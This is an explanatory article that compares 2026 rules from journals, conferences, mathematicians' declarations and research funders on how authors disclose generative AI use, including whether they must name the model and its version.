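Elsevier treats AI help with the manuscript differently from AI use in the research. For manuscripts, *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), updated in June, asks authors to name the tool, say what they used it for, and confirm that they reviewed the output. This statement goes in its own section just before the references. The policy's examples of generative AI are ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Claude and DALL·E, which are all products or model families, so writing "Claude" is presumably enough to name the tool.

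If AI was part of the research, the methods section must describe its use "in a reproducible manner", with the name of the model or tool, the version and the developer. The same applies to charts made from data. Asking for the most detail here is sensible, since readers need it to repeat the work. Code is an awkward case because the place for the declaration depends on what the model did. Authors who have a model write analysis code must declare it in detail in the methods section, but if the model only formats the code for presentation, they should declare it before the references.

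Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure. It also exempts AI features in assistive technology for people with disabilities, if authors use them only for accessibility. But authors must disclose substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organization of a passage, which makes the policy stricter than the proposal by Resnik and Hosseini. The difference affects many people, because a model that makes a paragraph more readable will usually change the structure of some sentences. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) cites a Danish survey with 2,534 responses in which almost half reported using LLMs to edit an article for readability.

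Under the policy's main text, the caption of an AI-made diagram should include the tool, its version and how the authors used it, but the sample captions include only the tool's name. An editor will probably accept a caption copied from the samples, even though it doesn't meet the main text's requirements.

Elsevier also tells authors to keep a separate record of "which tool and model was used", even when the published paper doesn't have to name the model, and to produce the record if an editor asks. The record could include logs, prompts, outputs and tracked changes. This is close to Aldawsari's proposal that authors tell the journal more than they tell readers, except that Elsevier's editors see the record only if they request it.

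The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and other medical journals, requires more detail about ordinary writing help. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) dates the latest revision to August and notes that it explains why some uses are forbidden. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a post on a news site for rheumatologists, authors who use AI to prepare a manuscript, search the literature or translate must give the software's name, version or extension number, manufacturer and dates of use in the acknowledgment section. There they must also describe how and where they used it and accept responsibility for the result. They must report research uses in the methods section and AI-made charts in the figure legend, again with the software's name and version. They don't need to disclose grammar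 and spelling checks.

The terms "software name" and "version" suit a statistics package, which displays its version number when it starts. They suit ChatGPT less well, because its menu may show only the model family. The most sensible reading is that authors should report the model as the version. The dates of use help, since a reader who knows that someone used ChatGPT's Pro setting in November 2026 can probably work out which model answered.

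According to RheumNow, the JAMA Network does not let authors use AI to generate or format references, or to draft opinion pieces, letters or online comments, even if they disclose it. Editors had received a surge of opinion pieces and letters from people without expertise in the topic, and reference lists that cited nonexistent articles. Naming the model would not have made either more acceptable. The RheumNow post's author discloses using AI to research and organize the post but doesn't give the tool, version or date, so the disclosure would not meet the JAMA Network's rules. Authors should check the JAMA Network's own table before they submit.

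The *Science* journals have changed their policy most sharply. After the ban of January 2023, they allowed AI-assisted text that November. *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the new rules required the full prompt. The current rules depend on how authors used AI. According to Manusights, authors who used it to draft or translate text, or to edit charts of their data, must declare this in the acknowledgements with the model name and version. Those who used it to generate or analyse data, or to write or edit code in a way that changes what the code does, must give the same details in the methods section. Another Manusights guide says authors don't need to declare using AI to make their language clearer.

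This is the clearest of the publishers' rules about naming because it requires the name of a model rather than a tool or piece of software, so "ChatGPT" would not satisfy it. The rule is as strict for a paper translated with AI as for an analysis run by AI. Requiring the version number for a translation seems excessive, though giving it takes the author very little effort.

Springer Nature published a new framework on authors' use of AI on 10 September 2026, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). Under its earlier policy, authors were to document LLM use "properly" in the methods section, or in a suitable alternative part if there was none, and had to decide for themselves whether that included naming the model. Many older guides still quote the earlier wording, so authors should use the new framework.

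### Oxford's survey and its new guidelines

Oxford University Press revised its guidelines on the same day, citing a survey as the reason. Its *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports answers from more than 2,600 researchers around the world. They strongly supported disclosure, but 74% were unclear about what to disclose, and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. One respondent said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and explained that they did not know what to disclose.

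The new guidelines cover books as well as journal articles. The publisher expects authors to be transparent about any significant use of AI, to review and verify what it generates, and to take care when they give it unpublished, copyrighted or sensitive material. The publisher's announcement presents these as the three main changes, and none of them is about identifying the model. That is understandable if three-quarters of authors don't know whether to disclose, because they need to learn that before they learn the difference between a model name and a snapshot. But authors also have to interpret "significant", and the editors Lingard and colleagues interviewed disagreed about which uses count.

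Only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford University Press survey recorded their use of AI while they worked. The rest would have to reconstruct it at submission, perhaps a year later. Most could remember that they had used ChatGPT, and some could remember the model, but hardly anyone would remember the version. Over two-thirds of respondents used chatbots on the open web for their research, and chat products often don't display the exact model. Researchers may therefore guess if a journal demands the version without warning. The survey also identified "frustrated trailblazers", who have benefited most from AI and worry most about the paperwork of disclosing it. They are more common among early-career researchers, so detailed rules may most burden the people with the least time to spare.

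The survey also suggests why a single rule for all subjects would be difficult. In the arts and humanities, 35% of respondents never used AI in their research, compared with 18% in the social sciences and 15% in science, technology and medicine. Many historians would therefore have no AI use to report on a form designed for laboratories.

### Treating AI like any other instrument

JMIR Publications, which publishes digital health journals, tries to avoid a special procedure for AI. During Peer Review Week in September 2026, Leung (2026) argued in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* that authors should report AI that did part of a study's work as they would "any other tool or instrument". If AI helped to generate, process or analyse data, its use should be described in the methods section rather than in a separate disclosure statement, which readers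 may treat as an afterthought. Authors should state precisely what the tool did, where they applied it and who verified the results.

Leung's main argument is about referees' time. Submissions are increasing, and a referee who knows which step a model performed can concentrate on that step. A blanket statement that the authors "used AI" gives the referee nothing to check and may cast suspicion on the whole paper.

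Leung asks authors to name the specific tool but does not mention a version, although the comparison with instruments implies one. A chemist who reports a mass spectrometer normally gives the manufacturer and model, and "we used a mass spectrometer" would look careless. The comparison is weaker in one respect. A spectrometer stays in the laboratory and its owner knows when someone repairs it, whereas a provider can replace a closed model or change the software around it, which is a reason to add the date of use.

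Leung also raises a problem that most of the other rules do not address. Companies sell "AI-powered" services for tasks such as literature reviews without adequately explaining the technology behind them, so an author who used one may be unable to find out which model it runs. The author could then only name the service and the date, and Leung suggests that the author may have to answer for choosing such an opaque tool. A rule that required a model name would at least make authors ask the company before buying the service.

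*Planetary Research*, a journal that scientists run without charging authors or readers, tells authors in *Use of Artificial Intelligence* to acknowledge AI in a scientific analysis as they would any other analysis tool. The amount of detail depends on how important and novel the result is. A trivial result may need little or no explanation, while a major one needs the full scripts and prompts, plus detailed information about the model's version and dependencies (the other software it needs to run).

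The journal does not require authors to disclose AI help with language, from spelling checks to translation and major changes of tone. It strongly advises against using AI for any other writing because of the risk of plagiarism. Authors who cannot explain their choices may have to defend the work in an online interview. This may be a better safeguard than disclosure, because someone who let a model do all the thinking will find it much harder to answer questions about the work than to fill in a form.

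Giving more detail for more important results is a good principle, and no other rule here states it so directly. But authors judge the importance of their own results, and they have an incentive to call a result major in the abstract and routine in the methods section. A referee can easily object if they do.

### Venues that want a statement from everyone

The American Astronomical Society (AAS), which publishes some of the main journals in astronomy and planetary science, has announced guidelines that will require a statement on AI use in every new submission from the fall of 2026. A committee of working astronomers wrote the guidelines after members asked for clarity in a survey. The committee also provides sample wording that authors can adapt.

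The AAS guidelines are unusual in scope. They cover AI use anywhere in preparing a manuscript, including text, code and generated images, "but not general use of AI in your research more broadly". *Planetary Research* does roughly the opposite, exempting language help and concentrating on the analysis. The AAS guidelines deal with how authors produced the paper, while the *Planetary Research* rules deal with whether someone else could reproduce the result. Reproducibility is the more important concern for the question of naming a model. The AAS announcement does not mention model names or versions.

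Among machine learning conferences, AAAI asks about any use of AI, and ICLR will require a statement from everyone starting in 2027. These rules determine whether authors must write a statement, but not how they should identify the model. The copied statements at ICLR 2026 suggest that asking for a statement does not by itself produce much information. Theoretical computer science conferences, such as STOC and SODA, and mathematics journals have been making their own rules.

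### A journal that discourages AI

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS), which would prefer authors to use very little AI, has the most demanding rules. It published its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors*, on 7 October 2026 and describes it as precautionary in two senses. The editors expect to revise the policy as philosophers reach more agreement and as AI changes, and until then they consider it less risky to be too restrictive than too permissive.

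They also give a reason specific to philosophy, which the policy treats as something done "by persons, for persons" and aimed at understanding, not merely at producing truths. On that view, a correct argument from a model could still be the wrong kind of contribution. People who think the point of a proof is its validity would disagree, as would those who think readers can gain understanding from an argument whatever its origin. But it is a coherent reason for a philosophy journal's editors to want to know about AI use even when referees can check every step.

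The journal requires authors to declare any use of AI in the conception, research and writing of a paper. It strongly discourages using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, to summarize other people's work, or to improve readability. The more an author relies on AI for these purposes, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. They are more lenient when authors use AI to compile preliminary reading lists or write code for formal models, or when the paper is about AI.

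The statement must appear immediately after the abstract. If the use was more complex than translation, a full account goes in an appendix or online supplement, listing the specific tools, the dates of use and the exact prompts for any output. Readers should be able to reconstruct the author's steps. Editors and referees also see the declaration, so it must not reveal who the author is. That could be difficult for someone who used a company's unreleased model.

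The policy calls for the "specific tool", but an author who followed its sample statement closely would give an exact date and leave the model uncertain. The sample credits a translation from German to "ChatGPT-5", with OpenAI's name, a date in August 2026 and the address of the chat service. ChatGPT is the product and GPT-5 is a model, and by that August the GPT-5 line included several other models. The policy's sample for other software does include a precise version, the invented "TextTool Pro 3.4".

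BJPS is right that prompts matter to readers trying to reconstruct the work. Romanov and Niederer tested whether models could identify a laboratory protocol. Accuracy was 0% in ten attempts when the background came before the task, and 100% when the task came first. With the background first, three different models scored between 0% and 30%. In this small test, the order of the prompt made more difference than the choice of model, so a statement that named only the model would have left out the more important fact. For a long conversation about an argument, though, the exact prompts could fill dozens of pages, and few readers would look at them.

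The bigger problem is that authors have an incentive to hide their use of AI. They risk immediate rejection if they declare help with readability, but risk retraction for not declaring it only if someone finds out. The policy also forbids referees and editors to put a manuscript into any AI tool, including the AI-text detector Pangram. This protects authors' confidentiality, but means the journal must rely mostly on authors' honesty. The editors might get more complete declarations if they promised not to reject papers for modest language help.

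### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules that specify how authors should identify the AI. "Tool" means that a product name is apparently enough.

| Venue or body | Help with the manuscript | Use in the research | Where it goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPE, February 2023 | Tool | Tool | Methods or a similar section |
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Tool | Tool | Cover letter and the paper |
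| PLOS, 2026 | Tool, and how the authors checked it | Tool, and how the authors checked it | Methods, or acknowledgements if there is no methods section |
| Elsevier, June 2026 | Tool; basic grammar checks exempt | Model or tool, version, developer | Section before the references; methods for research |
| JAMA Network, August 2026 | Name, version, maker, dates; grammar checks exempt | Name and version | Acknowledgment; methods for research; legends for charts |
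| *Science* journals, current rules | Model name and version; language refinement exempt | Model name and version | Acknowledgements; methods for research |
| BJPS, October 2026 | Tool and date; prompts for complex uses | Tool, dates, prompts | After the abstract, with an appendix if needed |
| Planetary Research, undated | Language help exempt | For major results: version, dependencies, prompts, scripts | In the manuscript |

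The rules differ more by purpose than by age, and newer ones are not always stricter. In its new section, ICMJE asks for no more detail about the tool than COPE did three years earlier. General codes set few requirements because they have to suit thousands of journals, while a small journal concerned with reproducing analyses can ask for scripts.

### One paper, three journals

Suppose a group of Brazilian planetary scientists collects 6,000 written reports from people who saw a fireball, a very bright meteor. Some witnesses claim they heard a sound at the same moment as the flash, long before ordinary sound could have reached them. The researchers have GPT-6 Astra label each report by whether it describes such a sound, and they check 300 of the labels by hand. They write the paper in Portuguese, have Claude Fable 5 translate it, and correct the translation with a spellchecker. They consider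 *Planetary Research*, an Elsevier journal and *Science Advances*, which follows the rules of the *Science* journals.

For *Planetary Research* they need to report only the labelling. The paper's main result depends on it, so the methods section should contain something like this:

> We labelled the reports with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (`gpt-6-astra`, medium reasoning effort) between 5 and 9 October 2026. The supplement contains the full prompt, our script and the software versions it requires.

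The translation needs no statement, because the journal counts it as language improvement.

The Elsevier journal needs two statements. The one above would do for the methods section, since it gives the model, version and developer and lets others repeat the procedure. The translation goes in the declaration before the references:

> During the preparation of this work, the authors used Claude to translate the text from Portuguese. They checked and edited the translation and accept full responsibility for the article.

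Naming the model as "Claude" is enough in the published paper, but the researchers should keep a note that it was Fable 5 in case the editor asks. Elsevier also wants someone who knows both languages and the science to check the translation.

*Science Advances* would accept the same methods statement. The acknowledgements, however, must identify the translating model:

> We used Claude Fable 5 to translate the manuscript from Portuguese into English.

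None of the three journals requires the researchers to disclose their use of the spellchecker. In all three, the researchers should report how often their hand-checked labels agreed with the model's, even if no AI rule requires it, because readers can't judge the result without that figure.

The statement about labelling hardly changes between journals, so the researchers could write the most detailed version once and use it everywhere. Disclosure of the translation varies more, from no mention to a product name to an exact model. This variation doesn't reflect how much readers need to know, because a mistranslated sentence could mislead readers of *Planetary Research* as easily as readers of any other journal.

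The AI guidelines of the AAS's *Planetary Science Journal* cover the use of AI to prepare a manuscript, such as translating it, but apparently not its use in the research itself, such as labelling data. An author who followed only these guidelines could disclose the translation and leave out the model that labelled the data. The methods section should still name that model, as it would name a telescope, because the model produced the data.

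Authors also don't know at the start which journal will accept their paper. If *Planetary Research* rejected this paper and the group had not recorded which Claude model did the translation, they would have to guess when writing the acknowledgements for *Science Advances*.

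## Mathematics and theoretical computer science: rules being made in 2026

Mathematics papers have traditionally had no methods section in which to name a model. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, explains in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* (2026) that every paper used the same methods, so there was nothing to report. Mathematicians read the literature, went for walks, talked at a whiteboard and eventually wrote out a proof. Anyone who doubted the result could check the proof without knowing how it was found. Kretschmer adds that proof made the field immune to the reproducibility crisis that troubled psychology and medicine.

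A proof that took a model an afternoon may now be as good as one that took its authors two years. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that LLMs can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. How a proof was produced affects how much credit its authors deserve and whether they can answer questions about it. Checking proofs has also become harder, because a model can write plausible pages much faster than a referee can read them.

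### De Bie's count

From 14 to 18 September 2026, De Bie opened every new preprint in the classical analysis and representation theory sections of arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers. He chose these sections because he follows both for his own research, and he included papers cross-listed from other sections. There were 152 papers by about 300 authors. He sorted them by what they said about AI.

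| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

If all the statements are true, AI contributed to the mathematics in at least 53 papers and at most 138, because it could also have contributed to any of the 85 papers without a statement. De Bie thinks that a third is probably too low. Of the 67 papers with a statement, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, but that proportion can't be applied to the other 85, since authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement.

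The two sections gave nearly the same result, which is mildly reassuring, but two branches of mathematics that one person happens to read can't represent the whole field. Even if they did, with a sample of 152 the 35% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points.

The week may also have been unusual. De Bie's letter to the authors mentions the previous week's news of OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration on 11 September criticizing AI's effect on the subject. Authors who had just read about these events may have been more willing than usual to add a statement. A second count in a quieter week would help to settle this and would show whether disclosure is becoming more common.

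De Bie's table doesn't separate statements that named a model from those that only mentioned AI. He published the full list of statements, so someone else could count the ones that named a model.

By mid-October he had received 33 replies, which ranged from promises to add a statement to refusals to name the model. Some were AI-generated. An arXiv editor promised to look into AI statements. The respondents were self-selected, so their letters illustrate the range of opinion but can't show how common any opinion is.

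De Bie's own advice goes further than most journals' rules. He says authors who used AI for mathematics should state which models they used, for which section, theorem or lemma, and in what capacity, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He also warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous, because it can mean checking a mathematical argument or checking its grammar. Authors who used no AI should say so too, although he found that some needed convincing.

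Journals may soon require some of this. De Bie reports that Springer has told the editorial board of a journal he serves that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year. Springer may be applying Springer Nature's September framework to mathematics, though De Bie doesn't connect the two. He also doesn't say whether the plan covers every Springer journal or whether a statement must name the model. If it need not, the rule would eliminate papers with no AI statement, by far the largest category in his table, but readers would still have to guess which model the authors used.

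### SODA 2027 and the case for detailed disclosure

Theoretical computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where a committee must judge many papers in a short time. Kretschmer served on the committee for SODA 2027, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. He had 42 papers to review and considered at least 12 of them low-quality and "AI-heavy".

Half of the 12 were so obviously poor that he didn't send them to outside reviewers. The other half were harder to detect. One received positive scores from experts who had read the first few polished pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's rules make this mistake easy, because the committee doesn't have to read more than the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. That rule was reasonable when an author needed months to produce another forty pages of proof.

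SODA required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule looked sensible, but in practice it was too vague to help. Authors who broke it wasted a lot of reviewers' time and were rarely disciplined, and only a few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. He concludes that journals and conferences must urgently make detailed disclosure mandatory, and that researchers should treat it as part of the research rather than an extra chore. He was surprised by how many colleagues disagree.

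Someone who submits a paper without reading it is unlikely to describe its origin carefully, so disclosure probably wouldn't solve much for such authors, and Kretschmer doesn't claim that it would solve every problem. But a detailed rule would make violations easier to punish. If authors must say which proofs came from a model and how they checked them, a committee that finds an empty proof on page 30 can point to a false statement. Under a vague rule, the authors can reply that they mentioned AI. Honest authors would also tell the referee which of the later pages most need reading, and for that purpose, where a model was used matters more than its name.

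Kretschmer's evidence comes from the papers assigned to one reviewer, and the share of bad papers in the whole conference may have been higher or lower. He also had to judge which papers relied heavily on AI by reading them, though one paper's authors confirmed that LLMs had written all of it. Other conferences have seen similar growth. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ITCS, another theory conference, rose by 66% in a year.

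### STOC 2027 and its template

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. Its 99-member committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if the rules stayed the same. After what it calls intense debates, the committee changed several rules. The *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, ends anonymity and requires authors to post their papers publicly before the deadline of 2 November 2026. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number and slightly above the range the committee expected.

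The video may show better than any AI statement whether the authors understand their paper. The committee worries about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about results that a model found for them, and naming the model would not solve that problem. Ending anonymity also removes one possible reason for not naming an unreleased model.

Authors must disclose substantive AI use in the paper, but the call exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to the grammar or clarity of their own text. Huiberts quotes STOC's template. Under the heading "AI methodology", authors name the tool, briefly describe what it helped with, list the sections it "materially affected", and say where to find more details. They also confirm that they verified the correctness and originality of everything, including the references.

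The template's line about sections is a real improvement on a blanket statement because it lets authors say precisely where they used AI. The line about the tool is weaker because authors could fill in "ChatGPT" without specifying which model they used.

STOC's call and the committee's explanation of its policies also differ slightly on how much authors should disclose. Under the call, an author who only had a model correct the grammar needs no statement. In its explanation, the committee expects everyone to "fully disclose" their use of AI tools and suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph for every paper, even one that used no AI. Meanwhile ACM, the computing society that STOC belongs to, has updated its policy to set expectations for responsible use instead of asking authors to disclose every use of an LLM, as quoted in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of another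 ACM conference, SIGCSE TS. The call is the safest guide for a STOC author, because it states what is compulsory.

Reviewers also have to disclose their use of AI. STOC's reviews will include a section on how the reviewer used it, and the *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum computing conference, requires the same information in a field of the review form. This seems fair to authors, who may want to know whether an objection to their proof came from a person or an AI.

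In August, Feige (2026) proposed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that the amount of disclosure should depend on how much the AI contributed. Papers would compete within up to four classes: no AI, AI contributions worth an acknowledgement, AI contributions worth co-authorship, and AI as the main contributor. Authors would have to name their AI tools only in the last two classes. In the second class, each author would instead declare that the AI's combined contributions would not have earned a human co-authorship, and that they contributed more than the AI did.

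Feige's threshold for naming has the advantage of using a judgment mathematicians already make about people, namely who deserves to be a co-author. But they often disagree about this, and here the only people who know what the AI did have an interest in the answer. An author might choose the second class because its papers look more impressive, and would then also avoid naming the model.

### Recording use and recording method

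Huiberts objects that STOC's template has the wrong title. It records that authors used a tool, which is a disclosure, and calls this methodology. In her view, a sentence saying that GPT-6 Pro proved Lemmas 1, 2 and 3 distributes credit without describing a method. When a model did a significant part of the work, she wants a full section that could easily fill a page, and she gives examples of what it might report:

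- which models the authors tried, how often they prompted each one on the problem, and what percentage of sessions produced the key ideas
- what subscription they used and for how long, how many tokens the work took, and what it would have cost at the price developers pay
- how they put the problem to the model, and what strategies and papers they suggested along the way
- where the model said its ideas came from when they asked it afterwards, and whether that was true
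- which unnecessary details the model gave and which important steps it left out
- the complete, unedited transcripts

The first item best shows why naming the model isn't enough. Two papers might each credit a lemma to GPT-6 Astra, even if the model found one proof in nine sessions out of ten and the other in only one out of two hundred. The credits would be identical, but a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a similar problem would draw opposite conclusions from the two success rates.

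Huiberts also points out that only the people who ran the model can supply this information. Others could in principle repeat the experiment, but once the paper is public, later models may have learned the answer from it. Recording the exact version doesn't solve this problem if the model can find the proof by searching the web.

Huiberts's example of a missed opportunity is popso, a program for solving optimization problems that Marcin Polkowski had an AI write. In his announcement, Polkowski asked how long it takes to write a competitive solver and contrasted the textbook answer, about a decade for a team, with his own experience. Huiberts likes the question but complains that he never seriously answers it. Polkowski advertised popso as written from scratch, but comments that Claude left in the code show that it used two existing solvers as a direct reference, which an honest methods section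 would have had to mention.

She contrasts this with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who each gave what she calls an exemplary amount of information after a result on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. They gave it in a talk and on a web page, but she would have liked to see all of it in the paper.

Some of what Huiberts asks for would be burdensome. Authors who got a proof on the first attempt would have to run the model many more times to report a meaningful success rate, and they may care only about the theorem. It seems enough for them to write that they ran one session and it worked. Raw transcripts can also contain unpublished ideas for the next paper. But she is right that such reporting is routine in other computational fields. Her list is most valuable when a paper is interesting partly because an AI found the proof, and much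 less so when a model supplied one routine estimate.

### A theorem credited to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. The paper's algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices.

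They credit the model, which they name as 6.2 Astra, with nearly all of the ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

This is much more informative than Gholami and Hajiaghayi's "some proofs". Readers know that credit for the ideas does not belong to the three people on the title page, and they know which model to try on a related problem. Under Feige's scheme, the paper would go in the class for work with AI as the main contributor, which also requires the authors to declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. Huiberts would still want to know how many attempts it took, because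 even a complete attribution to a named model does not include that number.

Gholami and Hajiaghayi cite the spanning-tree paper in the usual way, under the names of its three human authors. Readers who learn of the algorithm through such citations won't see the model credited unless they open the original paper.

### Models that nobody else can query

Anyone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra can test it on another problem. But when a company proves a theorem with an internal model, outsiders can read the proof and not test the model, even if they know its name. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The company announced in 2024 that it had solved three difficult competition problems, and the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, told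 Sloman that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors" because of commercial interest.

A group of mathematicians published recommendations for such cases on 29 September 2026. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey about an occasion when OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It expects them to continue, so it also sets out what they should publish.

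For each result, the company should name the model and give the prompts, at least a summary of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results together, it should say how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the models tried and failed to solve.

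The number of failures is probably the most useful of these for judging an unreleased model. Ten solved problems are stronger evidence of the model's ability if the company tried twelve than if it tried a thousand, and outsiders can't test the model to find out how often it fails. The name is the least useful at first, but it becomes more useful if the company later releases the model or reports a second result with it under the same name, because readers can then connect the results.

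These recommendations have a gap, because the list applies only to results that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the traditional norms of a preprint, peer review and talks, which never included naming a tool. A company could therefore have one of its mathematicians study the proof, publish in the usual way, and follow the recommendations without identifying the model. The group presumably did not intend this, and extending the list to all results from unreleased models would fix it.

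Some mathematicians oppose any effort to keep AI away from open problems. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, asks what public benefit could justify excluding a route to a discovery, and compares doing so to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value the slow process of experiment. He argues that a readable proof lets everyone study its new techniques. This is a strong argument against banning AI-assisted mathematics, but a weaker one against the request to stop using unreleased models, since companies could work on the same problems with publicly available models, and the public would at worst wait a few months longer.

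Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answers the Fields medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks understanding can come after the proof. He notes that the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and that it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. The comparison works for understanding a proof, but less well for understanding how someone found it. The people who classified the groups could explain to colleagues what they had tried, while a company that keeps its model and prompts secret withholds that information.

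### The Leiden Declaration

The most widely supported statement on these questions is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026. It came out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025, and a smaller group then spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

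The working group's first recommendation to individual mathematicians is to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. The section would cover LLMs, proof assistants such as Lean, and other mathematical software, so authors would no longer omit the computer algebra system that checked a calculation. The working group did not specify whether authors should give a model's name or version. It expects the form to evolve and refers authors to general principles of open science, which favour giving enough detail for others to reuse the work.

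The declaration also says that understanding a mathematical argument should in principle require "no proprietary knowledge or equipment". A clearly written proof from an unreleased model satisfies this, because readers need only the proof. However, they can't evaluate claims about the model's ability, and the working group separately criticizes companies that announce results in press releases without the information needed to assess them. It asks collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else, so their papers should have a disclosure section too.

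Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, took part in the Leiden conference but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026), he agrees with almost all of its eleven recommendations to individuals and raises no doubts about disclosure. He questions the recommendation that credit and responsibility should always belong to humans. An OpenAI model solved Erdős's geometry problem, and Gowers thinks the people who explained the proof, though they did so very well, should not get credit for the solution. He can imagine a future in which theorems no longer belong to mathematicians, much as most stars are not named after astronomers.

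Etingof and Gerovitch also want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. That would weaken one of the main reasons for disclosing AI use, which is to give fair credit for discoveries. Gowers would give most of the credit to someone who digests an AI's solution and explains it to others, and less to the person who typed the prompt. By that standard, Khanna, Putterman and Song deserve a good deal of credit for simplifying and clarifying the spanning-tree proof, but readers know this only because the three said which part of the work was theirs.

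## What funders ask for, and the attempt at one shared standard

Journals and conferences usually see a piece of research only when it is finished, but its funder may have known about it for years. Researchers can disclose AI use to a funder in the grant application, in reports on the work, and in the resulting papers. The big British and American funders have written mostly about applications, and few ask which model was used.

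### Applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has focused more on limiting AI in applications than on having applicants describe its use. AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The policy NIH (2025) published in August limits each principal investigator to six applications a year and excludes any application in which AI "substantially developed" the whole or any section. It does not require applicants to disclose AI use. In a list of reminders the following May, NIH (2026) told researchers to describe clearly how they used AI tools, but did not ask for the tools' names or versions.

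An applicant who follows that advice may give NIH grounds to reject the application. NIH does not define "substantially developed" in either text, so someone who had a model draft the background section and then rewrote half of it can't tell whether the application breaks the rule. If NIH detects AI after making the award, it can suspend or terminate the grant. That gives applicants a reason to describe their use of AI as vaguely as they can.

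The National Science Foundation (NSF), which covers most other sciences, is less strict. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) "encouraged" applicants to indicate how, and how much, they used generative AI to develop the proposal. Universities don't always pass this on accurately. Chorover (2026), in *Use of Generative AI in Research Proposals*, an email to colleagues at the University of Arizona, called disclosure a requirement. UCCS's *AI Usage in Proposals*, a guide from a university in Colorado, correctly says that NSF encourages it. The rule may change soon, because NSF is revising its guide for applicants. Comments on the proposed version closed on 24 August 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information* (2026).

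In June 2026, Young observed in *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* that neither UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, nor Wellcome, a large medical research charity, had specified a format for disclosure, and this was still true in July. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* and Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* give the same examples of substantive use, such as developing hypotheses, analysing data and generating code. Both exempt translation into English. Wellcome requires applicants to declare substantive use on the application form, whereas UKRI expects transparency and lists uses that "could be declared". Neither funder asks for the name or version of the model.

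Both funders also promise that a declaration will not affect the assessment, and UKRI forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This seems a better way to get honest answers than NIH's. UKRI's *Generative artificial intelligence in application and assessment policy* once said "Applications should not cite the use of generative AI tools", and it dates the revision of that sentence to December 2024.

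UKRI and Wellcome also belong to the Research Funders Policy Group, a group of seven British bodies that revised its common position in June 2026. Its *Funders joint statement* calls it best practice to acknowledge "any outputs" from generative AI in an application. Read literally, that includes the translated paragraph that UKRI and Wellcome exempt. But the group refers applicants to each funder's own policy for what they must declare, so the exemption still applies.

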